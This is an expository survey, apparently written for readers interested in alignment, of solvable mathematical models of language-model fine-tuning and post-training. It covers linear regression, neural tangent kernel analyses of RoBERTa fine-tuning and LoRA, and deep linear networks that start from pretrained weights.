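# Solvable models of fine-tuning and post-training, and what AI alignment needs from them

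## Fine-tuning, post-training and what it means to solve a model of them

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers start with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage, pretraining, produces the base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally unsuited to practical use until further training adapts it. All later training is post-training. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data in post-trained models, lists the three usual ingredients: supervised fine-tuning on model answers, preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives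 scores for them. Supervised fine-tuning normally comes before preference optimization, partly because that order makes training more stable, according to *Value Drifts* (2025), which follows how a model's values change during post-training. Fine-tuning more broadly means any further gradient training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset or a new objective.

Fine-tuning and post-training introduce much of the behaviour that concerns AI alignment, such as following instructions, refusing dangerous requests and matching human preferences. A theory should predict what a given model will do after training on a given dataset with a given objective, including on inputs that the dataset did not cover. Nobody can calculate this for real language models. Solvable models are simplified networks and datasets for which the calculation is possible.

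### The objectives

Let $f_\theta(x,y)$ be the score that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_\theta(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f_\theta(x,y')}}$$

A language model does this one token at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product over its tokens. Supervised training takes a prompt with a known good response $y^*$ and lowers

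$$L_{\text{sup}}(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x),$$

averaged over the dataset. Pretraining uses the same loss, with the next token of ordinary text as the answer, so that supervised fine-tuning differs from pretraining only in its data and its starting point.

Preference data consist of a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The usual assumption is that a person prefers $y^+$ with probability $\sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))$, where $r$ is a hidden reward and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and reads the reward off the language model itself. In the formula that *Value Drifts* gives, $r$ equals $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the one with which the preference stage began, and $\beta$ is a positive constant.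 The prompt term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$L_{\text{pref}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of the responses that the model itself produces:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

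The reward comes from a model of human judgments or, in mathematics and coding, from an automatic check of the answer. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write the objective in this form and call the language model a policy, the standard reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model.

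### A solved example: linear regression

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. As the steps shrink to zero, the path of the weights follows a differential equation called gradient flow, $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L(\theta)$. Most of the solvable models use gradient flow because differential equations are easier to solve than long chains of discrete steps.

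Linear regression is the simplest case. The predictor is $w\cdot x$ for an input $x$ with $D$ coordinates, and the loss on $P$ examples is $\frac{1}{2P}\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$. Suppose some weight vector $w^*$ fits the labels exactly, and let $\Sigma=\frac1P\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ be the covariance matrix of the (centred) inputs. Gradient flow then reads

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\Sigma\,(w-w^*).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ has $D$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_k$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ measures how much the data vary along $v_k$. Write $e_k=v_k\cdot(w-w^*)$ for the error along one of them. The equation splits into $D$ separate ones, $de_k/dt=-\lambda_k e_k$, and each has the solution

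$$e_k(t)=e_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t}.$$

This model is solved in the full sense, because the formula gives the weights from the data, the starting weights and the training time, and the weights determine the prediction on any input. The error along an eigenvector halves by $t\approx0.7$ if $\lambda=1$, but only by $t\approx69$ if $\lambda=0.01$, and it never changes if $\lambda=0$. Fine-tuning a linear model therefore leaves its pretrained weights unchanged along every direction absent from the new data.

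Gradient flow ignores the step size. With a learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along $v_k$ by $1-\eta\lambda_k$. This stays close to exponential decay while $\eta\lambda_k$ is small, but the error diverges once $\eta\lambda_k$ exceeds 2. In real networks, the step size also has effects that gradient flow does not reproduce. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the curvature of the loss rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, then hovers there. The step size matters in fine-tuning too. In a toy model in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), large learning rates make the network forget pretrained features that the new task does not need, while small ones keep it close to them.

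Adding a second layer makes the speed of learning depend on the starting weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with output $W_2W_1x$, which is still linear in the input but depends on a product of two sets of weights. For suitably aligned starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, the strength $u$ with which the network represents one input-output relationship of true strength $s$ follows $\tau\,du/dt=2u(s-u)$, where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. The solution is a sigmoid, with a plateau followed by a quick rise that comes sooner for stronger relationships. With $s=\tau=1$, reaching $u=0.5$ takes about 3.5 units of time from $u=0.001$ and about 1.1 from $u=0.1$. Earlier training therefore affects how fast a network learns as well as where it begins.

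### Features, lazy training and rich training

A feature is a direction or function of the input that the network's hidden layers represent and that later layers can read. The simplest model of fine-tuning, a frozen-feature readout, freezes all the features and trains only the last layer, so the output is $w\cdot\phi(x)$ with a fixed feature map $\phi$. The output is linear in $w$, so with a squared loss the regression solution above applies with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$. Pretraining affects fine-tuning through the eigenvalues. A feature that pretraining has amplified has a large eigenvalue, so fine-tuning learns quickly along it.

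A network's features may hardly change during training even if every weight is free to move. Theorists call such training "lazy", and call training "rich" if it changes the features substantially. In the lazy regime, the output is almost exactly a linear function of the small weight changes, so the mathematics reduces to that of linear regression, with the neural tangent kernel (the inner product of the network's weight gradients at two inputs) in place of the covariance.

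The regime depends largely on scale. Simon and colleagues reproduce a well-known experiment by Chizat and co-workers in which a network of 200 hidden neurons, its output multiplied by a constant, learns to imitate a network of three. When the constant is 0.1, the weights grow a good deal and gather around the directions of the three target neurons. When it is 30, the loss still falls but the weights barely move, because the multiplier magnifies the effect of tiny changes. In very wide networks, the regime depends on how the last-layer weights shrink as the width grows. The features freeze if the weights shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, but keep evolving if they shrink in proportion to one over the width.

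The regime also affects which solution training finds. With fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies an especially simple network. There, lazy training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is spread over many coordinates, while rich training finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is concentrated on a few.

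### Target functions and the proportional limit

A theorist needs to know the right answer to define a model's error, so the standard approach is to create a synthetic task in which a known target function labels random inputs. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach through the statistical physics of the 1980s and 1990s. The literature often calls the target function a teacher and the trained network a student, but in weak-to-strong research the teacher is a weaker model that supplies labels to a stronger one. In models of fine-tuning, the choice of target determines how the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are related. For example, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) uses a target with $m+1$ neurons, of which pretraining has already recovered $m$, so fine-tuning has one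 new feature to find.

Exact formulas for the error usually need one more idealization, the proportional limit, in which the number of examples $P$ and the input dimension $D$ go to infinity at a fixed ratio $\nu=P/D$. In this limit, random fluctuations between datasets average out, and the error becomes a deterministic function of $\nu$.

The regression example shows how this works. With isotropic Gaussian inputs and $\nu<1$, the examples span only a fraction $\nu$ of the directions in input space. Gradient flow removes the error in those directions and leaves the rest untouched, so the final test error is

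$$\mathcal{E}=(1-\nu)\,\lVert w^*-w_0\rVert^2,$$

where $w_0$ is the starting point. If $w_0=0$ and $w^*$ has length one, this is $1-\nu$, the baseline against which Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, measure the benefit of pretraining. Suppose instead that pretraining has supplied a $w_0$ at squared distance 0.2 from the target. With half as many examples as dimensions, the error is 0.1 where training from zero would give 0.5. A $w_0$ farther from the target than the origin does harm. It is a solved model of fine-tuning, if a very poor one: its features are the raw inputs, and nothing in it can learn a new one.

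### Why post-training is harder to solve

Random starting weights are easier to analyze than pretrained ones. A few numbers describe them statistically, mainly the scale of each layer, and in an infinitely wide network the neurons are independent of one another, so an equation for one typical neuron describes them all. Pretrained weights depend on the pretraining data in complicated ways. Lauditi and colleagues can follow two-layer networks through both pretraining and fine-tuning, because pretraining affects fine-tuning only through the state of the neurons when pretraining ends. This isn't true of deeper networks, where the equations for fine-tuning involve the whole history of both stages.

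One can get around the difficulty by choosing a network so simple that pretraining is solvable too, as Anguita and colleagues do, or by assuming what pretraining produced. Boursier and Flammarion take the second approach, setting $m$ hidden neurons exactly equal to the target's and adding one tiny random neuron. This assumption lets them prove a theorem about a nonlinear network, but it leaves out anything that pretraining learned badly or by accident, which may be what alignment most needs to understand.

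Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that supervised training does not have, because the training data depend on the model. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a correct one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. The model has a single adjustable score $\theta$ for the correct response, which it produces with probability $p=e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$. Gradient flow gives $d\theta/dt=1-p$ on the supervised loss and $d\theta/dt=p(1-p)$ on the expected reward. The extra factor $p$ appears because the model has to produce the correct response before it can be rewarded for it. Starting from $p=0.001$, supervised training takes about 8 units of time to raise $p$ to 1/2, and reward training takes about 1,010.

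That calculation uses exact gradients. With sampled responses, a batch of 100 contains a correct one about one time in ten, and otherwise the estimated gradient is zero. Correct samples are far rarer when responses are long, since uniform guessing finds a correct sequence of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$ with probability $k^{-N}$. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) traces the dependence on the base model to this probability. In linear regression, one diagonalizes $\Sigma$ once, but here the data distribution changes with every step, so there is no fixed matrix to diagonalize.

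The supervised loss reaches its minimum only when the good response has probability one, whereas the pairwise preference loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities and so does not determine their total probability. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.4 (preferred), 0.4 (rejected) and 0.2 (a third that appears in no pair), and training moves them to 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78. With $\beta=1$ and the starting model as reference, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.10, yet the preferred response becomes half as likely. Whether this happens depends on the network's features and the path of training, not on the objective alone, so a solvable model has to include responses that are not in the dataset.

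The behaviour that matters also often lies outside the training distribution. Most solvable models report the average error on fresh examples of the fine-tuning task, but a developer who fine-tunes a model on code may care more about whether it still refuses to help with a crime. The formula for $w(t)$ in the regression example covers this case. An update on input $x$ changes the prediction at $x'$ in proportion to $x\cdot x'$, so we can add up the changes at any $x'$. But nothing in the Gaussian inputs corresponds to "a question about code" or "a request for help with a crime", and a theory of off-target effects needs to account for how the network represents the two. The choice of which parts of the network to train also matters. Anguita and colleagues cite earlier results in which, compared with training only the readout, fine-tuning the whole network gave better accuracy on inputs like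 the training data but sometimes worse accuracy on inputs unlike them.

### What theorists have solved so far

Supervised fine-tuning has the largest number of solvable models. Kernel regression describes networks that stay in the lazy regime. For linear networks there are exact formulas, and for diagonal linear networks Anguita and colleagues calculate the final error from the initial weights, through both pretraining and fine-tuning. They use the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics whose results have often been confirmed later. For infinitely wide networks, Lauditi and colleagues have a closed formula in the linear case and, for nonlinear two-layer networks, equations that must be integrated numerically. Models in which fine-tuning learns a feature that pretraining did not are rare. Boursier and Flammarion prove that this can happen with a number of examples proportional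 to the input dimension, and they observe that most earlier theory in effect treats fine-tuning as a linear adjustment around the pretrained weights.

Weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, can be solved as two successive regressions. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) treats both models as readouts on fixed random features. The tractable models of preference optimization are softmax models, also with fixed features.

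In reinforcement learning, most results are bounds, which are weaker than the regression formula because they limit how long training can take without describing the course of learning. Recent work by Huang and colleagues and by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyses softmax policies over frozen pretrained features. It bounds how many samples or steps training needs, given how often the base model already produces a correct answer. Huang and colleagues note that most earlier guarantees either assumed a uniform starting policy, which removes the base model from the problem, or could not rule out poor results from a good base model.

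## Fine-tuning a language model as kernel regression

The lazy regime is the most direct way to get a solvable model from a real pretrained network, because it simplifies neither the architecture nor the pretraining data. It relies on a linear approximation that may be poor, so a large part of the work in this area is checking that approximation.

### From one gradient step to a trained model

Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights and $f_\theta(x)$ a single output of the network, such as the score of one answer. For weights close to $\theta_0$,

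$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $\nabla f$ lists the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. One step of gradient descent on a training input $x$ moves the weights by $-\eta\chi\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\chi$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at $x$. Putting this into the approximation for a different input $x'$ gives

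$$\Delta f(x')\approx-\eta\,\chi\,K(x',x),\qquad K(x',x)=\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x')\cdot\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x).$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel. The ratio $K(x',x)/K(x,x)$ is the change in output at $x'$ divided by the change at $x$. If it is zero, the step does not change the output at $x'$, and if it is negative, the outputs at $x'$ and $x$ move in opposite directions. This gives a theory of off-target effects for a single step, and a theorem on subliminal learning starts from a similar calculation.

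If the gradients keep their initial values, the same kernel governs the whole of training. With a squared loss on $P$ examples $X$ with labels $y$, gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{df(X)}{dt}=-\frac1P\,K(X,X)\,\big(f(X)-y\big),$$

which has the same form as the regression equation, so the error along an eigenvector of $K(X,X)$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays as $e^{-\lambda t/P}$. If no eigenvalue is zero, training removes every error on the training set, and the output at any input $x'$ ends at

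$$f_\infty(x')=f_{\theta_0}(x')+K(x',X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_{\theta_0}(X)\big).$$

Pretraining affects the prediction only through the initial outputs and the kernel. The prediction uses one coefficient per training example, however many weights the network has. The cross-entropy loss used for real language models gives no such closed formula, but the kernel still determines how each example affects every output.

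For example, suppose $K(x,x)=4$ for every input and $K(x',x_1)=1$. Fine-tuning on $x_1$ alone until the output at $x_1$ has risen by 1 raises the output at $x'$ by 0.25. A developer who wants to prevent this could add an example $x_2$ whose label is the pretrained model's output at $x_2$. If $K(x_1,x_2)=K(x',x_2)=2$, the formula gives a change of zero at $x'$.

Jacot and co-workers, who introduced the kernel in 2018, proved that it stays constant during training when an infinitely wide network starts from suitably scaled random weights. A pretrained model is finite and its weights are not random, so the proof does not cover it. One can still compute its kernel, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this empirical kernel depends on the chosen inputs and the current weights. Whether it stays constant during fine-tuning has to be measured.

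### Fourteen tasks on RoBERTa

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt found that kernel regression on the gradients of pretrained image models came within six percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) later carried out the first systematic test on a language model. It defines kernel behaviour by two properties: the output changes as the linear approximation predicts (linearization), and the gradients stay close to their pretrained values (fixed features).

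Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step using running averages of its past gradients. Early in training and at a small learning rate, Adam reduces to a rule in which every weight moves by the same amount and the gradient supplies only the direction. The derivation above then gives

$$\Delta f(x')\approx-\eta\,\text{sign}(\chi)\;\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x')\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\big).$$

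This kernel is not symmetric in $x$ and $x'$, and it can spread an update much further than gradient descent does. Suppose a network has two weights, and its gradient is $(3,\,0.1)$ at $x$ and $(0,\,2)$ at $x'$. A gradient descent step on $x$ changes the output at $x'$ by about 2% as much as the output at $x$. Under the sign rule the figure is about 65%, because the second weight moves as far as the first even though it barely affects the output at $x$. The reduction holds only for early training. Littwin and Yang found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

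The theorem on when fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour requires the task to be what Malladi and colleagues call natural. This means that, as the network's width goes to infinity, the pretrained model already answers every example correctly, so $\chi$ vanishes before fine-tuning starts. The weights then need to move very little, and kernel behaviour follows for a broad class of architectures that includes transformers. The prompt matters because it can help a task meet this condition. To classify a film review, for example, one appends "It was" and a blank, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible", which turns the task into the kind of gap-filling the model was pretrained on. A new, randomly initialized classification layer can't meet the condition at any width.

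The evidence for the condition is thin. When Malladi and colleagues compared a model with a wider (and also deeper) one, the average $\chi$ was lower in the wider model on four of nine tasks, higher on three and the same on two. The condition also fits alignment training badly, because a developer who trains a base model to refuse requests it would otherwise answer is deliberately using examples the model gets wrong.

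The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight model that fills in masked words but does not write text, on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class and five random samples of each dataset. The kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 tasks, and on eight of those the training run itself showed kernel behaviour. The table gives some of the accuracies Malladi and colleagues report for 64 examples per class with Adam. The linearized network puts the weights that fine-tuning reached into the linear formula, while kernel regression solves for its own coefficients.

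| Task | Pretrained | Linearized | Kernel regression | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| CR (product reviews) | 86.2 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 51.2 | 60.4 | 65.4 | 74.2 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 48.1 | 55.1 | 60.8 | 67.9 |
| SNLI (the same, other texts) | 49.8 | 56.9 | 64.1 | 76.9 |

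On sentiment tasks, the kernel's results are close to those of fine-tuning, but the gap depends on the prompt. On SST-2 with plain gradient descent, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by 0.5 points with the prompt and by 7.9 points without it.

Training consistently showed no kernel behaviour on QNLI, MNLI, SNLI, a question-classification task and a task on the polarity of opinions. Malladi and colleagues suggest that unnatural prompts were the reason. The question-classification prompt was little more than a colon, and the kernel scored 82.0% on that task against 92.6% for fine-tuning. This explanation works less well for the entailment tasks. The pretrained model was well above chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel failed, and near chance on another entailment task, RTE, where the kernel did well. On MNLI, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning with gradient descent grew with more data,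 from 8.3 points at 64 examples per class to 11.0 at 512.

The threshold for fixed features was also generous. Malladi and colleagues counted the kernel as fixed if its entries changed during fine-tuning, on average, by less than twice their original size. The average relative change was 0.66 on SST-2 with 64 examples and 9.63 on question classification. They chose the thresholds by hand and ask readers to check the underlying numbers. These numbers support using the kernel to predict accuracy on easy tasks, but they do not show that the kernel stayed constant.

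The kernel may also explain why low-rank adaptation (LoRA) works. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains an added product $BA$ of two thin matrices, where $B$ starts random and $A$ starts at zero. At the start, the gradient with respect to $A$ is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the random matrix $B^\top$. Random projections onto enough dimensions nearly preserve inner products, and the kernel consists of inner products between gradients, so LoRA has almost the same kernel as full fine-tuning. This argument explains LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning is close to kernel regression.

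### Making fine-tuning linear with a penalty

One can also change the training so that the linear approximation holds better. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ to the loss, which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. For a squared loss and gradient flow they prove that

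$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert\le 2Lr\,\frac{1-e^{-\rho t}}{\rho}.$$

Here $r$ is the size of the pretrained model's error on the training set, and $L$ limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights. Without the penalty the bound grows in proportion to $t$, and with it the distance never exceeds $2Lr/\rho$. Writing $L'$ for the corresponding limit on how fast the gradients change, they then bound the gap between the outputs of the network and those of its linearized version on the training inputs:

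$$\lVert f_t(X)-\bar f_t(X)\rVert\le 2L^2r\left(\frac{4L'r}{\rho}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\rho t}}{\rho}\right).$$

A stronger penalty shrinks the term with $L'$, which measures curvature, but not the 1 beside it. That 1 appears because the linearized model in the proof trains without the penalty, so a very strong penalty holds the network at its starting point while the linearized model still fits the data. The bound also grows with training time, and it covers only the training inputs. Alignment would need a similar bound at inputs unlike the training data.

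The experiments applied LoRA to RoBERTa-base and trained with cross-entropy and a variant of Adam, whereas the theory assumes squared loss and gradient descent. On CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, raising the penalty strength from 0 to 10 cut the output gap from 1.47 to 1.12 and left accuracy at about 80%. At strength 50, accuracy fell to 74.6%. On SST-2, a strength of 10 reduced the distance from the pretrained weights from 2.52 to 0.34, but the output gap fell only from 2.79 to 2.30, and every strength from 0.1 to 2 gave a larger gap than no penalty at all. In these runs, the penalty controlled the distance much better than it controlled linearity.

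Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also propose predicting how well fine-tuning will work from the kernel's condition number (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, with a small constant added to both), which they compute from 32 examples before training. Across four datasets, accuracy was higher where the condition number was lower, but the datasets differ in many other ways that could explain this. Within a single dataset, the condition number was little help in choosing which layers to train. On Yelp reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 across four choices of which weights to train, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%.

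Malladi and colleagues measured whether ordinary fine-tuning is nearly linear. The penalty instead imposes linearity on a modified procedure, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover fine-tuning without it. Developers could adopt the modified procedure if it made side effects easier to calculate, but these experiments did not test whether it does.

### Training the readout first

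A common recipe trains only the last layer, or readout, until it fits the new task, and then trains the whole network. It often beats ordinary fine-tuning, especially on inputs unlike the training data, and the usual explanation is that it distorts the pretrained features less. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, use the kernel to show where this protection comes from. Write the network as $f(x)=V\phi(x)+b$, with readout weights $V$ and features $\phi$, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\phi(x)$ with respect to the weights below the readout. With several output classes the kernel is a matrix, and it splits into two parts:

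$$K(x,x')=\big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')+1\big)I+V J(x)J(x')^\top V^\top.$$

The part with $I$ comes from training the readout and does not depend on $V$. The part with $J$ comes from training the layers below and grows with the square of the size of $V$. The distance the features move in one step grows only in proportion to $V$, so a network with larger readout weights can correct a given error with less movement of its features. The errors left after the readout stage are also smaller, which reduces the movement further.

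Tomihari and Sato checked this with RoBERTa-base. On a small entailment dataset, training the readout first raised the norm of $V$ from 0.95 to 24.8, a factor of 26. The part of the kernel due to the lower layers grew about 520-fold, not far from the 680-fold growth expected from squaring 26. On RTE, LoRA moved the features by 10.6 without training the readout first and by 4.6 with it. The large weights also made the model overconfident, but rescaling its output scores after training corrected most of the overconfidence.

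Tomihari and Sato's analysis qualifies the earlier account of LoRA. In a two-layer linear model, LoRA leaves the readout part of the kernel unchanged and multiplies the lower-layer part by the adapter's rank times the variance of its random starting weights. On the small entailment dataset, with no readout stage, the lower-layer part had norm 13.9 for full fine-tuning and 0.02 for LoRA, so LoRA was initially close to training the readout alone. They treat fine-tuning as a single pass over the data with a fixed kernel, which they list as the main limitation of their work.

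### How far the kernel moves

The linearized model keeps the gradient at each input fixed, and therefore also how much any two inputs affect each other. This excludes feature learning, although the hidden activations can still move, as Tomihari and Sato's calculation shows. If the pretrained kernel between coding questions and requests for help with a crime is zero, then in this model training on code never changes the refusals. In a real network, training on code could build a feature that both kinds of prompt share, and further steps would then affect both. The one-step formula would still hold approximately at each moment with the current gradients, but one could no longer calculate the final model from the pretrained one.

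*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that the kernel changed systematically when BERT-small, a small language model, was fine-tuned on 1,024 film reviews. As training went on, the kernel became better aligned with the labels, meaning that it increasingly treated reviews with the same label as similar, which a fixed kernel cannot do. On a news-classification task, Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel matched fine-tuning in accuracy, but the Adam runs themselves did not show kernel behaviour. They attribute this to the larger learning rate that their search had selected.

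Some recent theory therefore assumes less than a constant kernel. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives how a model's alignment score changes during supervised fine-tuning by assuming only that the relative structure of the kernel between tokens stays roughly stable. The evidence for this assumption comes from earlier experiments that trained all the weights of base models for a limited time, so it does not extend to long runs. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses cosine similarity to track the kernels of two 8-billion-weight models during LoRA training on financial sentiment. Cosine similarity ignores changes in overall scale, so this too tests only relative structure. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) claims to prove that the kernel of a pretrained transformer decoder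 stays stable if the network is wide enough. Whether a given language model is wide enough, for a given dataset and length of training, still has to be measured.

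## Linear networks that start from pretrained weights

Kernel regression keeps a network's features fixed during training. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, and the matrices before the last one compute features that change during training. Theorists can still solve its training dynamics for a range of starting weights. The network can only represent linear functions, so it is a poor model of what a language model knows. But its layers interact during training, which changes how fine-tuning affects an earlier solution.

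### Learning one mode at a time

The two-layer network $W_2W_1x$ learns nonlinearly because the gradient for each matrix contains the other matrix. Saxe and colleagues reduce the problem to pairs of numbers. The singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes, each of which links one direction in input space to one direction in output space with a strength $s$. With uncorrelated inputs and aligned starting weights, the modes do not interact. Let $a$ and $b$ be the sizes of the first-layer and second-layer weights along one mode. The network represents this mode with strength $u=ab$, and gradient flow gives

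$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

Each layer's speed depends on the size of the other, so when both are small the network hardly learns at all. If the two layers start equal, the strength grows from $u_0$ as

$$u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0},$$

which is the sigmoid curve behind the plateaus described earlier. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength. With $\tau=1$ and $u_0=0.001$, a mode of strength 0.1 needs about 23 units of time to reach half its final value, against the 3.5 given earlier for a mode of strength 1. The network has all but finished with the strong relationship before it makes visible progress on the weak one. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, the formula also fitted linear networks that started from small random weights, and a nonlinear network on the same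 task, although they expect the nonlinear agreement to depend on the task.

Saxe and colleagues analyse a network that first learns to reproduce its own input and then trains on a labelled task. The first stage leaves the network with strengths near one along the principal components of the input (the directions in which the data vary independently). The resulting weights are a good starting point for the second stage only if the input directions that matter for the task coincide with the principal components. This was approximately true of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where a pretrained five-layer linear network learned faster than one that started from small random weights, even counting pretraining time.

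### The balance between the layers

The two equations above keep $b^2-a^2$ constant. Writing $\lambda$ for this constant, we can combine them into one equation for the strength:

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4u^2}\;(s-u).$$

When $\lambda=0$ and $u$ is positive, this is the sigmoid case. When $|\lambda|$ is large, the square root is almost constant, so every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate, as in the lazy regime. Changing the relative size of the layers therefore moves a network between rich and lazy training.

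Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended this to whole two-layer networks whose starting weights need not line up with the task. They require uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, and weights that satisfy $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top=\lambda I$. Gradient flow preserves the last condition, so a network that satisfies it before pretraining still does when fine-tuning begins, and the same closed formula covers both stages. The formula gives the network's output, hidden representations and neural tangent kernel at every moment of training. When they applied it to a sequence of tasks, they found that training on a later task could overwrite what the network had learned from an earlier one, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

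The balance can determine whether fine-tuning reverses a learned relationship. Suppose pretraining has left a mode at $u=-1$, the fine-tuning target is $u=1$, and $\tau=1$. If $\lambda=0$, the speed is $2|u|(1-u)$, which falls to zero as $u$ approaches zero, so the network unlearns the old relationship but never learns the new one. If $\lambda=0.1$, the speed at $u=0$ is 0.1, and the mode reaches $u=0.5$ after about 3.3 units of time. Dominé and colleagues prove that reversal fails at $\lambda=0$ and succeeds otherwise. In simulations, rounding errors eventually let networks with $\lambda=0$ escape from $u=0$, but only after a very long delay.

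Dominé and colleagues also changed $\lambda$ between pretraining and fine-tuning. As $\lambda$ increased, performance on the new data improved and training converged faster. Performance fell as $\lambda$ approached zero. A large positive $\lambda$ means a large readout and small first-layer weights, which still carry the structure of the pretraining task. This fits Tomihari and Sato's kernel analysis, in which a larger readout lets the network correct its errors with less movement of the features. Dominé and colleagues didn't test the effect of changing $\lambda$ on practical networks.

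### Which solution fine-tuning selects

When many weight vectors fit the data, the starting point helps to decide which one training finds. Let $w$ be the product of all the weight matrices, so that the output is $w\cdot x$. Let $w_0$ be its value after pretraining and $w^*$ the vector that generates the new labels. Split each vector into a part in the span of the training inputs, marked $\parallel$, and the remainder, marked $\perp$. In this notation, ordinary regression ends at $w^*_\parallel+w_{0\perp}$. For a network of $L$ layers, Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, proved that

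$$w_\infty=w^*_\parallel+\left(\frac{\lVert w_\infty\rVert}{\lVert w_0\rVert}\right)^{\frac{L-1}{L}}w_{0\perp}.$$

The theorem assumes that the network learned the pretraining task perfectly, that fine-tuning reaches zero training error on noise-free labels, and that the weights were balanced before pretraining. Weights are balanced when $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}=W_jW_j^\top$ for every pair of adjacent layers, which is the case $\lambda=0$ above. Random weights very close to zero nearly satisfy this condition, and gradient flow preserves it.

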